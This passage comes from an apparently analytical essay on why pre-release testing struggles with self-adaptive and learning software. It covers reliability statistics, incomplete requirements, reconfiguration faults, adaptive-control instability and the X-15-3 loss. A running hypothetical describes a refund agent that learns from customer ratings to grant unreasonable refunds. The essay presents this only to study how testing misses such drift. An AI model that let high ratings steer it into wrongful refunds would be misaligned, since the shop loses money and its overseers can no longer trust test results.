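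Despite these results, statistical testing can still be practical when software acts rarely and runs quickly, or when its reliability target is modest. In Butler and Finelli's figures, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months if the software has to respond only once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. As for modest targets, Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline that forbids assuming a failure probability below 0.0001 per demand for safety-critical software. A plant then needs other layers of protection, but 29,956 tests without a failure are enough to support the 0.0001 figure for the software. A shop that can accept one bad refund in a thousand needs only 2,995 such tests, as long as the agent stays as it was when tested.

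### Can evidence carry over to a changed system?

Salako and colleagues report that under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. This is severe, because any change discards the whole record. They object that small changes seldom make a system drastically worse, so the old record should still count for something, though it is hard to decide how much.

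Bishop and colleagues start with a system that doesn't change. They ask how long it can be trusted, given how long it has run safely, instead of trying to prove that it is safe for its whole life. The developer first states a probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumptions about everything else. If the developer is 92% sure, a period without accidents supports 95% confidence that the system will run without one for a further period five times as long. A test fleet that doesn't change and has run safely for two months could therefore run for another ten, and safe operation during those months would extend the period again. They call this "confidence bootstrapping".

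If cars join the fleet at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time, so driving another five times the distance covered so far takes only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as the period so far. The method also depends heavily on the initial 92% confidence. To make a prediction about a hundred times as much driving as has been recorded, the developer must start out almost as confident as they want to end up. A single accident destroys the confidence completely, which Bishop and colleagues consider reasonable early on but unsuitable for a large fleet, which will eventually have accidents.

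All this assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues think that is realistic for a self-driving truck in a mine, but not for cars that receive frequent upgrades. For those, they propose counting the old version's safe miles as the new version's if the developer can convincingly show that the change did not make the car less safe. Any error is then on the cautious side.

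The old version's record alone can't justify believing that a change is harmless. Salako and colleagues give several other possible reasons to believe it. For example, an engineer may have removed a known defect, or added an independent safety device that can only stop dangerous actions, so that the new system fails only where the old one would have failed too. Some doubt remains even then, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults.

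A small chance that a system is much less safe than expected can account for most of its estimated risk. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of new airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in 10 million per flight, while the other 10% have one in 100. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which group it belongs to faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the less safe 10%. Similarly, if the shop is 99% sure that an update left its agent's failure probability at 0.0001, but there is a 1% chance that it rose to 0.05, the failure probability to plan with is about 0.0006.

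More evidence from before a change doesn't always help. Salako and colleagues considered a car that has driven safely in one city and is about to start in a second. The company is fairly sure, but not certain, that conditions in the second city are no worse. At first, each safe mile in the first city reduces the number of safe miles needed in the second, sometimes to zero. Past a certain point, the number needed rises again, without limit. This happens because the company's stated beliefs allow for a car that is almost perfect in the first city and poor in the second, and a very long clean record in the first city fits that possibility best. To prevent the rise, the company needs a reason to rule that possibility out, such as a study of the roads in the second city.

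*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this reasoning to a car that stays in one city as the season changes from autumn and winter to spring and summer. It combines the cold-season record with weighted evidence from the new season, so less new driving is needed. The assessor must believe that the warmer months are at least as safe as the colder ones. Better light and drier roads support that belief, but more cyclists and children on the streets would count against it.

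Bad evidence should carry over as well. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is repaired, it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes on record, and to assume that the repair changed nothing, than to start counting again from zero. A tester who starts again, even out of caution, ignores what the failure showed about the program.

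The case for relying on earlier test results after a system changes is strongest when the changes are few, someone examines each one, and the effects stay local. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even in conventional software, after a long series of fixes, the next one may be as likely to do harm as good. Bishop and colleagues say we cannot assume that an attempted repair to a machine-learning system will make failures rarer.

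The doubt also grows with the number of changes. If each change has a 99% chance of being harmless, and the chances are independent, the probability that 100 changes are all harmless is about 37%. The shop's agent makes 100 changes to its memory on an ordinary morning, and nobody examines them.

The shop could still argue that some limits hold however the agent changes. Suppose separate, fixed code blocks every refund above $200. If that code is correct and every refund has to pass through it, the limit holds whatever the agent remembers. A fixed check that works only most of the time gives less assurance. Bishop and colleagues note that one can't estimate the effectiveness of a vehicle's safety monitor separately from the vehicle it watches. Likewise, a fraud filter that caught 99% of the bad refunds the agent proposed in March may catch a smaller share in October, because the changed agent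 sends it a different mix of cases.

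## Can the requirements be fully known before release?

Testers can count failures only if they know what a failure is. For some programs, a complete specification defines this before anyone writes code. For others, people discover part of what they want only by using the program or reading its output, so tests written before release don't cover that part.

### Programs that become part of the world they serve

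In *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, Lehman (1980) sorted programs into three types by how they relate to their surroundings. A lukasschwab.me blog post (2024) illustrates the types with three programs based on one mathematical puzzle. An S-program does exactly what a formal specification defines, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Changes in the real cities don't affect whether its answer is correct. A P-program solves a problem that its makers can only approximate, such as a game in which the player directs imaginary salespeople. An E-program carries out a human activity, such as managing real salespeople, and so becomes part of the world it models.

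The tax program's calculation is close to an S-program once the tax year is over, although people may still dispute what the law means. The shop's refund agent is an E-program. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) summarises three reasons why such programs are under constant pressure to change, and all three apply to the shop.

Writing the specification takes judgement, and poor judgements show up once the program is in use. The shop set a deadline for returns, but the case of the customer with the broken kettle shows that nobody decided whether the deadline applies to faulty goods. People also change their behaviour in response to the program. If customers notice that the agent refunds anyone who mentions a late parcel, some will tell others, and the shop will need a rule about claims it can't check. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the program, such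 as a new consumer law.

A more careful analyst might have thought of the kettle in March. The tip about late parcels is harder to foresee, because it depends on how the agent behaves and how customers interpret that behavior.

Lehman and Ramil (2003) wrote in *Software Evolution* that software does not generally adapt itself to a changed situation, so people have to respond to this pressure by changing the program. A manager hears a complaint and changes the requirement, then a programmer changes the code and can test it. The refund agent skips most of these steps because ratings go straight into its memory and alter its behaviour, without anyone having to restate what it should do. It may therefore follow a rule that nobody wrote and no test covers.

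Lehman and Ramil also argued that no specification of an E-program can be complete. The world has an unlimited number of properties and a specification mentions only some of them, so the program contains an assumption about each one left out. Any of these assumptions may be false or become false, so nobody can guarantee that the program will keep satisfying its users, which they call the software uncertainty principle. One of their examples is London's ambulance dispatch system, which failed in 1992. Its developers had overlooked that drivers could not work its complicated interface while driving.

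The argument is sound but limited, because most of the properties left out, such as the colour of the ambulances, make no difference. Lehman and Ramil report that a false assumption lay behind every failed system they had recently examined. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one can describe almost any failure that way afterwards. To learn how often the gaps matter, someone has to examine why tests missed real failures.

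### Why did the tests miss these faults?

Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, did this for five applications. Three were plugins for Eclipse, a tool for writing programs, and the other two were OpenOffice, an office suite, and Nuxeo, a system for managing web content. They went through 412 Eclipse reports from 2015, and 99 OpenOffice and 56 Nuxeo reports from September 2016. They discarded those containing only technical crash data and studied 119 in detail (63 for Eclipse, 26 for OpenOffice and 30 for Nuxeo).

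They blamed 36 of the faults on poor testing. One plugin, for instance, reported a conflict between two identical files that had received the same changes on separate branches of a project. Detecting conflicts is one of the plugin's main jobs, so its developers should have tried such a basic case. The researchers judged the other 83 faults, or 70%, to be field-intrinsic, for one of four reasons:

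| Why testers could hardly have found the fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Too many combinations to try | A plugin could not compare a file with a link to another file after someone had moved that other file |
| Unknown condition in the application | A plugin failed to retrieve folders whose names ended in a space, which its specification did not mention |
| Unknown condition in the environment | A plugin could crash under heavy load on one version of the software that runs Java programs, because that version reordered the plugin's operations in an undocumented way |
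| Condition that testers could not reproduce | A plugin ignored code that used lambda expressions, a feature that Java gained only after the plugin's developers had built it |

Having too many combinations to test was the main cause for all three groups of programs, reaching 73% for OpenOffice. The two kinds of unknown condition together made up 10–20%. The developers of the file-comparison plugin knew what a comparison should do but couldn't try every arrangement of files. The folder name is a better example of a missing requirement. The study therefore supports the claim that testers can't try everything much more strongly than the claim that nobody knows what the program should do.

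Only two faults were classed as impossible for testers to reproduce. Both were in Eclipse plugins and appeared because the program's environment had changed after release. Such changes therefore explain very little of the 70%.

Most of the combination faults involved the user's environment, and only 18% came from particular inputs. Of all the field-intrinsic faults, 78% needed something from the user's environment, most often a file or other resource (49%) or a particular operating system (20%). These environments can vary enormously. *Field Testing of Software Applications* (Gazzola, 2019) cites a count of more than 24,000 different Android devices in 2015.

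Once the right conditions were in place, the failures were easy to trigger. Gazzola and colleagues could work out the steps for 70 of the 83, and 54 of those took three actions or fewer. A tester who knew which files and settings to prepare could have found many of these faults in minutes.

The 70% figure covers only faults that escaped testing, so it does not show that 70% of all faults are field-intrinsic. If a team found 900 faults before release and missed 100, of which 70 were field-intrinsic, those 70 would be 7% of the total. Better testing would also raise the share of field-intrinsic faults among those missed, because it would remove more of the ordinary ones.

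The labels are a matter of judgement too. Two of the researchers classified the reports independently, and the whole group discussed the disagreements. When they had no specification to consult, they counted a condition as unknown if the input seemed to have little to do with the purpose of the function that failed. They consider 70% a cautious estimate, because an incomplete report may omit the reason a fault was hard to find. But "too many combinations" means too many for a reasonable budget, and the same budget covers more combinations as tests become cheaper to write and run.

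The programs in the study did not learn from their users or reconfigure themselves. The refund agent would probably have a larger share of conditions that testers cannot reproduce, because the memory it will have in October doesn't exist in March.

### The oracle problem

In 14 of the 83 field-intrinsic cases (17%), the program reported an error. In another 25 (30%), it crashed, which any user would notice. The remaining 44 failures (53%) were silent. The program kept running, and a user could recognise the failure only by knowing what should have happened.

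The true proportion of silent failures could be higher or lower. The researchers discarded reports that contained only crash data, which probably removed crashes from the sample and so raised the silent share. But users can't report failures they never notice, so the sample may also be missing silent failures.

Silent failures are hard to catch because of the oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding whether an output is right. Unlike a crash, a wrong refund looks much like a correct one. Gazzola points out that the problem gets worse after release, because testers no longer choose the inputs and so can't work out the expected answers beforehand. Testers know the correct outcome for the simulated customers in τ-bench, but not for real ones.

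Some questions have a right answer that is expensive to find. For example, a shop can pay someone to open a returned box and check that it contains a kettle. Other questions have no right answer until the shop decides on one, such as whether a loyal customer should get a refund one day after the deadline.

Comparing outputs, as Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues did with tax returns, avoids part of the problem. The shop could send its agent two requests that differ only in the customer's name and check that both get the same reply. It would have to start both conversations from a copy of the same memory, or the first could influence the second. The comparison would expose unequal treatment, but the shop would still have to ask a person whether both customers should have been refunded or neither.

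### People who change their criteria as they read

A person's answer may depend on what they have just read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while trying out EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check the output of language models. It proposes criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as instructions to another model. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

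Nine practitioners with experience building products on language models each used the tool for up to 40 minutes. In the task the researchers supplied, a model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each one. It was supposed to leave out hashtags. Participants could change the model's instructions, and three did.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two of the five at first marked down any output in which some item in the list was not a proper noun. After reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant did not want Nike in the list if the tweet mentioned it only as "#Nike", while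 a third accepted Nike as long as the hash sign was removed.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe it as circular, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading. If this is right, a shop can't finish its acceptance test until it has seen what the agent writes.

The examples suggest two different processes. In the hashtag case, the participants seem to have discovered a requirement, since they had never considered the question before the output made them choose. In the proper-noun case, the model kept breaking the rule and the judges relaxed it, which looks more like giving way. Discovering a requirement improves the test, but if judges give way, the system's output has helped set the standard for its own test. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a judge may also relax a rule because it was too strict.

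Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, comparing the situation to courts, which keep getting cases that no earlier ruling covers. Their study can't establish that criteria never settle, because it spent only forty minutes with nine people. The participants were also judging someone else's task and had nothing at stake if the list of names was poor. A shop that has handled returns for ten years would presumably start with firmer criteria.

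A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024; conference version 2026), supports this guess. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such experts' services. Each participant read three requests to a language model, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models went through the same steps.

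The experts could specify many criteria in advance. Before seeing any answers, dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein. But reading the answers led them to revise their criteria. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, she added a rule against those diets by name. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but after reading the answers they wrote an average of 4.2 each.

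Some of this change may come from the study's design. The researchers asked people to refine their lists and gave them more time to do it, with no comparison group that got the extra time without seeing answers. But if a rule excludes a diet that an answer just recommended, that answer clearly helped prompt the rule. The language models, by contrast, mostly turned what was already in the answers into criteria and did not add rules about what was missing or wrong. A shop that let a model write its tests from the agent's own replies would risk approving the agent's mistakes.

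Over several weeks, inconsistency in people's judgments may matter more than a change in their standards. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate a set of research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. The participants were not told that one idea, written by humans, appeared in both rounds. Agreement between the two ratings of this idea was only 0.59, where 1 means identical ratings. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance, and the researchers weighted originality, clarity and the other criteria about the same in both rounds.

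Despite the paper's title, these results fit noise at least as well as drift. The distinction matters in practice because a shop can reduce noise by averaging several people's answers, but averaging won't help if everyone's standard moves in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned an automatic rater to the scores from the first round and used it to choose new AI-written ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. When the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. So the tuning may have helped a little or not at all. Without the repeated idea, they could have reported the 0.29 as progress. A shop could use the same method by mixing a few old conversations into each batch its staff grade.

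Even when people all give the same score, they may not share a standard. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of language-model answers sometimes gave the same score for different reasons. Two employees may both approve the late refund for the kettle, one because the kettle was faulty and the other because the customer was loyal. They will disagree when the next late request comes from a loyal customer whose kettle works, or from a new customer whose kettle is faulty.

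### Requirements that leave some room

One reply is that engineers can write uncertainty into the requirements. Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, in *RELAX* (2009), observed that researchers had paid much more attention to monitoring the requirements of self-adaptive systems than to writing them. They proposed a language, also called RELAX, that lets engineers loosen an ordinary "shall" statement and state what is uncertain. They illustrated it with smart homes.

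Whittle and colleagues later defined the language in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. Instead of true or false, it gets a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the shop first writes that the agent shall answer every refund request within two minutes. On the busiest day of the year this may be impossible, and an agent that takes three minutes would fail the requirement just as completely as one that never replied. A looser version asks for an answer as soon as possible, and gives a reply after t minutes the value

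v(t) = 1 if t ≤ 2; (10 − t)/8 if 2 < t < 10; 0 if t ≥ 10.

A reply after four minutes scores 0.75. The figures are invented, but they show how a tester can still judge an agent that has adapted to a busy day, perhaps by giving quicker, less thorough answers. The shop still has to choose the curve and the lowest score it will accept.

This approach also helps with criteria that judges relax as they go. An engineer could write down beforehand that "every item is a proper noun" may loosen to "most items are," and state a limit. If the shop decides in March how much slowness or clumsy wording it will tolerate, it can notice in October that its staff have started tolerating more.

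Loosening a requirement doesn't help with a question that nobody has considered. The shop can relax the deadline for returns from "within 30 days" to "within about 30 days", and the customer with the kettle will probably get a refund. But if the shop never considered faulty goods, it has no rule to relax. Some requirements should also stay strict. In Shankar and colleagues' study, one participant distinguished criteria that an output may sometimes fail from those that "must absolutely pass".

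### Requirements that can be settled in advance

A shop can be certain of some things its agent must never do, even if it can't describe everything the agent should do. For example, the agent must not refund the same item twice or show one customer another's address. These rules don't depend on how the shop feels about loyal customers, and a short program can check the payment records for duplicate refunds.

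Lehman's own work supports this approach. He held that engineers can keep dividing an E-program until they can write every part as an S-program, which they may treat as complete and correct for the time being. For the refund agent, this works well for the code that calculates the amount due or blocks a second payment. It is much harder to see how it would work for the language model, because its replies don't follow from a formal specification.

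A system can be made of correct parts and still not be useful. Lehman noted that an E-program can be formally correct but useless, and that one that breaks its specification can still satisfy its users. An agent that refused every refund would never pay twice for the same item, but it would be useless to a shop. Fixed rules therefore protect against particular kinds of harm, but following them is little evidence that the agent does its job.

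Even simple rules contain assumptions. "Never refund more than the customer paid for the item" assumes that the shop will never owe the customer more than the item's price. If the shop sends someone the wrong kettle, it owes them the return postage as well. Lehman and Ramil recommend that developers write such assumptions down and review them regularly and whenever the program or its surroundings change. A short list is easier to review, which is a good reason to keep the absolute rules few and simple.

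The shop could also decide in advance that the agent must pass any request the policy doesn't cover to a member of staff, whose decision can then become part of the policy and of later tests. Nobody would have to predict the broken kettle, but the agent would have to recognise that the policy doesn't cover it. An agent that has learned from its ratings that refunds please customers may grant one instead. The shop could test for this in March with made-up cases outside the policy, but it would only be testing the agent as it was before the ratings came in.

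## What goes wrong when a system reconfigures itself while running?

Some systems adapt only by rules that people wrote before release, as the shop's agent does when it switches to a cheaper language model at busy hours. A few such rules can produce a very large number of configurations, and some faults appear only while the system is moving from one to another. These problems arise even though this ought to be the easiest kind of adaptation to test, since testers can read the rules in advance.

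### Counting configurations and transitions

Suppose a system has n optional components, each of which can be on or off. It then has 2ⁿ configurations. From each one it can switch to any of the 2ⁿ − 1 others, so the number of transitions is

2ⁿ(2ⁿ − 1).

Ten components that can each be on or off give 1,024 configurations and 1,047,552 transitions between them. This counts a switch from configuration A to configuration B separately from a switch from B to A, because turning a component on takes different steps from turning it off. At a minute per test, testing every configuration would take about 17 hours, and testing every transition would take about two years. An eleventh component would double the configurations and roughly quadruple the transitions.

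The number of components may also grow after release. *Behavioral Maps* (Lima dos Santos, 2023) gives the example of a system that downloads new software when someone plugs in a new sensor. Lima dos Santos also examined three self-adaptive systems while they ran and found that some design flaws, such as components that depend on each other in a circle, existed only in certain configurations. These flaws make software harder to maintain but don't necessarily cause failures. Because they vary between configurations, inspecting one configuration can give a misleading picture of the rest.

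Silva and colleagues summarise twelve challenges of testing self-adaptive systems, taken from a 2016 review of 25 studies. Faster computers help with the first, the growing number of configurations, but much less with some of the others. Testers have to foresee which changes in the surroundings will matter and when they will affect the system, and simulate those surroundings realistically. They also need a way to catch a wrong configuration that the system puts together at run time. In the health service, for instance, a new alarm company may join a year after release, and no earlier test can have included it.

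### Faults in the switch itself

A system can fail while switching between two configurations that each work. *Testing Adaptation Policies for Software Components* (Dadeau, Gros and Kouchnarenko) uses the example of the Cycab, a self-driving vehicle that finds its position by GPS, WiFi or both. Using both is more accurate but drains the battery faster. To add GPS, the software switches on the GPS component, connects it to the component that merges the two signals, and starts it.

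Suppose the software later disconnects the GPS just after the merging component has requested a position from it. The merging component may wait for a reply that never comes. The vehicle passes a test with both signals and a test with WiFi alone, because neither test disconnects the GPS during operation. Cheng and colleagues therefore require a system to maintain its essential properties before, during and after an adaptation, without losing data or interrupting transactions.

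The shop's agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose the first model promises a customer a refund once her parcel arrives, and the rules then pass the conversation to the cheaper model with only the last few messages. The cheaper model has no record of the promise and refuses the refund. If the shop ran every test conversation on one model from start to finish, both models could have passed.

The fault in this example depends on when the switch happens, so even a million tests, one for each transition of a ten-component system, might miss such faults. The order of events can also matter, and Silva and colleagues cite a 2022 study of self-repairing systems that names it as a source of unpredictable behaviour. If the Cycab's battery runs low just as the vehicle enters a WiFi zone, the result may depend on which event the software handles first.

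The rules can also be wrong. One Cycab rule gives a high priority to removing the GPS when the battery is below 33 and both the GPS and WiFi components are present. It doesn't check for a WiFi signal, so unless another rule covers that case, a vehicle with a low battery could switch off its only source of position. Programmers also have to decide what "high" means in practice. Dadeau and colleagues look for high-priority rules that never take effect when they should, low-priority rules that take effect too often, and rules whose conditions can never be met.

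### Repairs that hide faults

A system that repairs itself can pass a test even when the part under test fails, because the repair hides the failure. Eberhardinger, Anders and colleagues (2016), in *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms*, call this error masking. Their example is software that sorts power plants into groups that must each meet a share of electricity demand. A good grouping spreads the unreliable plants, such as solar farms, across the groups. If a faulty algorithm puts most of the unreliable plants in one group, the other plants in that group can still meet demand by constantly adjusting their output, so a test of the whole system does not reveal the fault.

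The adjustments the fault causes still cost money and leave the group with less capacity for the next cloudy day. A tester who records how often the system adapts, as well as whether it succeeds, is more likely to notice the fault.

Masking also happened in flight. The X-15-3, one of three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft of the 1960s, had an adaptive flight controller. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that pilots generally did not notice when an electronic component failed, because duplicate parts and automatic adjustments made up for it. NASA counted this as a strength, and it was one for a pilot during a flight. But an aircraft that flies normally after a failure may have less protection against the next one, and the pilot can't tell this from how it flies.

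### A stability proof and its missing lags

A controller that adjusts numbers, rather than switching components on and off, has no finite list of configurations to test. Engineers can sometimes offer a mathematical proof instead. By the end of the 1970s they had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller would remain stable, meaning no signal would grow without limit. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these proofs relied on an assumption that real machines don't satisfy.

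Control engineers call the thing they control the plant. In the main example, the designer believes that the plant follows

dy/dt = −y + 2u,

where u is the plant's input and y its output. The controller should make y follow a command r in the same way as a faster model, whose output y_M obeys

dy_M/dt = −3y_M + 3r.

It sets the input to

u = k_r r + k_y y

and keeps adjusting the two gains, k_r and k_y, according to the error e = y − y_M:

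dk_r/dt = −r e and dk_y/dt = −y e.

For the plant the designer has in mind, gains of k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 match the model exactly.

The simulated plant had an extra, much faster stage between input and output. In engineers' notation, the designer expected 2/(s + 1), but the plant was

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The extra stage is easy to overlook because it changes the size of the response by less than half a percent when the input completes a cycle about every six seconds. However, the proof assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags between input and output. The designer's plant has a relative degree of one, but the simulated plant has a relative degree of three.

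In one simulation, Rohrs and colleagues set the command to zero and added a constant disturbance of 3 to the output. With no command, y_M stays at zero and e equals the measured output y, so

dk_y/dt = −y².

A square is never negative, so k_y can only fall. This would be harmless in the designer's plant, where a more negative gain only strengthens the correction. In the simulated plant, the loop becomes unstable once k_y drops below about −17.

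By these equations, k_y takes about 13 minutes to reach the point of instability. Until then the output looks settled and even moves closer to its target, so the system would have passed a ten-minute test. The time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance, so a disturbance a tenth as large would take about 22 hours to cause instability.

The frequency of the test signal also mattered. When the command oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles per second, the simulation became unstable within 20 seconds. At that frequency the loop's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second caused no instability.

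A fixed linear controller can also suffer from unmodelled lags, but disturbances can't make a stable fixed loop unstable, so an engineer can check its safety margin once. In the adaptive controller, disturbances move the gains, so the margin depends on everything that has happened since the controller was switched on. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the number of lags was part of the domain knowledge, K, and the proof held only if K was true.

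Researchers disputed from the start how much the example shows about adaptive control in general. In an earlier version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 they accepted the algorithms where a stable backup controller or another "safety net" was available.

In a reply printed with the 1985 paper, the control engineer Karl Johan Åström attributed the problem to uninformative data. A constant command provides only enough information to determine one gain, so a controller that adjusts two can drift. He suggested using a more varied, low-frequency command, or switching off adaptation when the data are poor.

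Later researchers found further remedies. Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory* discusses the example among several failures that theorists have since explained, and *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* presents a method that stabilises the same plant. The example therefore doesn't rule out adaptive control, but it shows that a correct proof and a successful test can both miss a failure when they rely on the same wrong model of the plant.

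### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15-3 flew from dense air to the edge of space, where its tail surfaces had almost no effect. The controller therefore had to adjust its gain, which is how strongly it moved those surfaces in response to an error. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then held it near that point. The controller met all its performance specifications in acceptance tests, which took up the first seven of its 65 flights.

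The aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of a scientific probe began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams had no reliable control during that time, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. It came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as far and as fast as they could go. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

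Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from these oscillations. They list the controller's design as a contributing factor, because it let a failure in the control system interfere with the pilot's control. They also say the oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the controller off, as he was supposed to, when he changed to manual control.

But they trace the accident to a lack of environmental testing. Managers had not required it for experimental equipment that they did not consider critical to flight, and this was the probe's first high-altitude flight. Ground control also saw signs of trouble and could probably have saved the aircraft by aborting the mission.

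Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the controller a larger role. They simulated the aircraft with the electrical disturbance represented as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and oscillated much as the real one had, and they concluded that the controller's gains could not compensate for the change. In their simulation, a modern adaptive controller recovered from the same failure.

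However, Dydek and colleagues assumed the 80% loss. They had no recorded flight data and worked from the radio transcript. Their simulated aircraft also never recovered from the spin, whereas Adams's did. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data, so the NASA team's account of the sequence is more reliable. The evidence strongly supports a link between the controller and the final oscillations. It also supports a smaller contribution to the earlier loss of control, but not the claim that the controller started the accident.

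The case is also weak evidence that testing before release can't deal with adaptation. The controller's tendency to oscillate near maximum gain was already known, and engineers could have done the missing probe test, an ordinary one, on the ground. But the acceptance flights did not show how the controller would behave after an electrical fault, a spin and a steep dive in quick succession.

One accident also cannot show how dangerous adaptive controllers are in general. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA has not abandoned adaptive control. The control system planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows from the X-15's design, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

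### How far can testers reduce the problem?

A million transitions is a worst case, because components usually constrain one another. Suppose the ten components form five pairs, and exactly one component in each pair must be on. That leaves 32 configurations and 992 transitions between them. If the system also changes only one pair at a time, it has 160 transitions, which a team could test in an afternoon at a minute each. These smaller numbers hold only if the software enforces the constraints, so the team also needs to test that it does.

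Sampling can reduce the number further. Six well-chosen configurations are enough to include every combination of settings for any two of ten independent components. Lima dos Santos's framework can generate tests this way, using a method called combinatorial test design. The six tests will reveal any fault that always appears when two particular components have particular settings, provided the oracle can recognise it. They may miss a fault that depends on the settings of three components, because they leave out at least a quarter of the possible three-component combinations.

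Testers can sample transitions in the same way. Each component has one setting before the switch and one after, so ten components have 20 settings, and eight transitions can cover every combination of any two. But testers can still miss a fault that depends on the exact moment of the switch, like the lost promise of a refund.

Testers can also focus on the adaptation rules, which are usually far fewer than the configurations they produce. Dadeau and colleagues generate sequences of events according to how likely they are in use, then check which rules applied and which ones the system followed. Testing twenty rules may take only a few dozen sequences, but this method rarely tests unlikely ones.

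Another option is to check the system while it is running. Cheng and colleagues point out that much of what was open during development is fixed by then. A system with ten components is in one known configuration at any moment, so a check has to cover at most 1,023 possible transitions instead of a million.

Isolated testing deals with masking by removing the mechanisms that could hide a fault. Eberhardinger and colleagues run the grouping algorithm in a simulated environment, without the power plants' own adjustments. Their oracle checks rules such as whether every plant belongs to exactly one group and whether each group is within the allowed size, so testers don't need to know the best grouping. The oracle also checks intermediate results, because one phase of an algorithm can hide an error in another.

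This method tests whether the algorithm produces a valid new grouping and passes it on correctly, but not yet whether the system detects that it needs one. The test also advances all the components in step, which may rule out some of the awkward timings that occur in real use. A grouping can also meet every size limit but put too many solar farms together, unless someone has written a rule against that.

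Testing the adaptation logic in isolation also can't reveal problems in how it interacts with the machine it controls. Before the X-15's adaptive controller first flew, engineers had tried the same concept on an F-101 aircraft. When they connected the new controller to a ground simulator with a full-size copy of the X-15's control system, they found that the X-15's linkages had much more lost motion than the F-101's, which caused trouble during simulated returns from high altitude. NASA also reports problems with actuator speed and structural vibration. Engineers found all of these problems before the first flight.

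## What goes wrong when a system learns after it has been tested?

A team that writes switching rules can at least read them before release. When a system learns from use, the rules it will follow in October don't exist yet in March, so the team can't read them in advance. The shop's agent, for example, learns from its customers' ratings to refund late parcels, and different customers could have taught it to do something else.

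### An agent that changes after every task

Shao and colleagues use the update rule θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), in which the record of each task (τᵢ) and the feedback on it (rᵢ) can change any or all of an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (θᵢ). A designer chooses f to maximize the agent's score over many tasks. The score usually measures performance, and safety influences the choice only as far as it affects the score. If a wrongly granted refund earns 95 points out of 100, an update that leads to more such refunds counts as an improvement.

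After a hundred tasks, the agent's behavior depends on its starting parts and on a hundred records and ratings that didn't exist when the shop tested it. The agent's own actions also influence the ratings it gets, so an early accident can have a lasting effect.

Suppose that, at release, the agent wrongly grants 1% of unreasonable refund requests. The first such refund earns a high rating, and with that rating in its memory the agent grants 70% of them. In the March test, every conversation starts with an empty memory, so the shop measures a failure rate of 1%, which is correct. Once the agent has handled 100 unreasonable requests, the chance that it has wrongly granted at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The failure probability for the next request is then

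0.634 × 0.70 + 0.366 × 0.01 ≈ 0.45.

These figures are invented, but they show why a bigger test of the first state doesn't help. Testing more conversations with an empty memory would make the shop's estimate of the 1% more precise without revealing the 45%.

### What a memory can do

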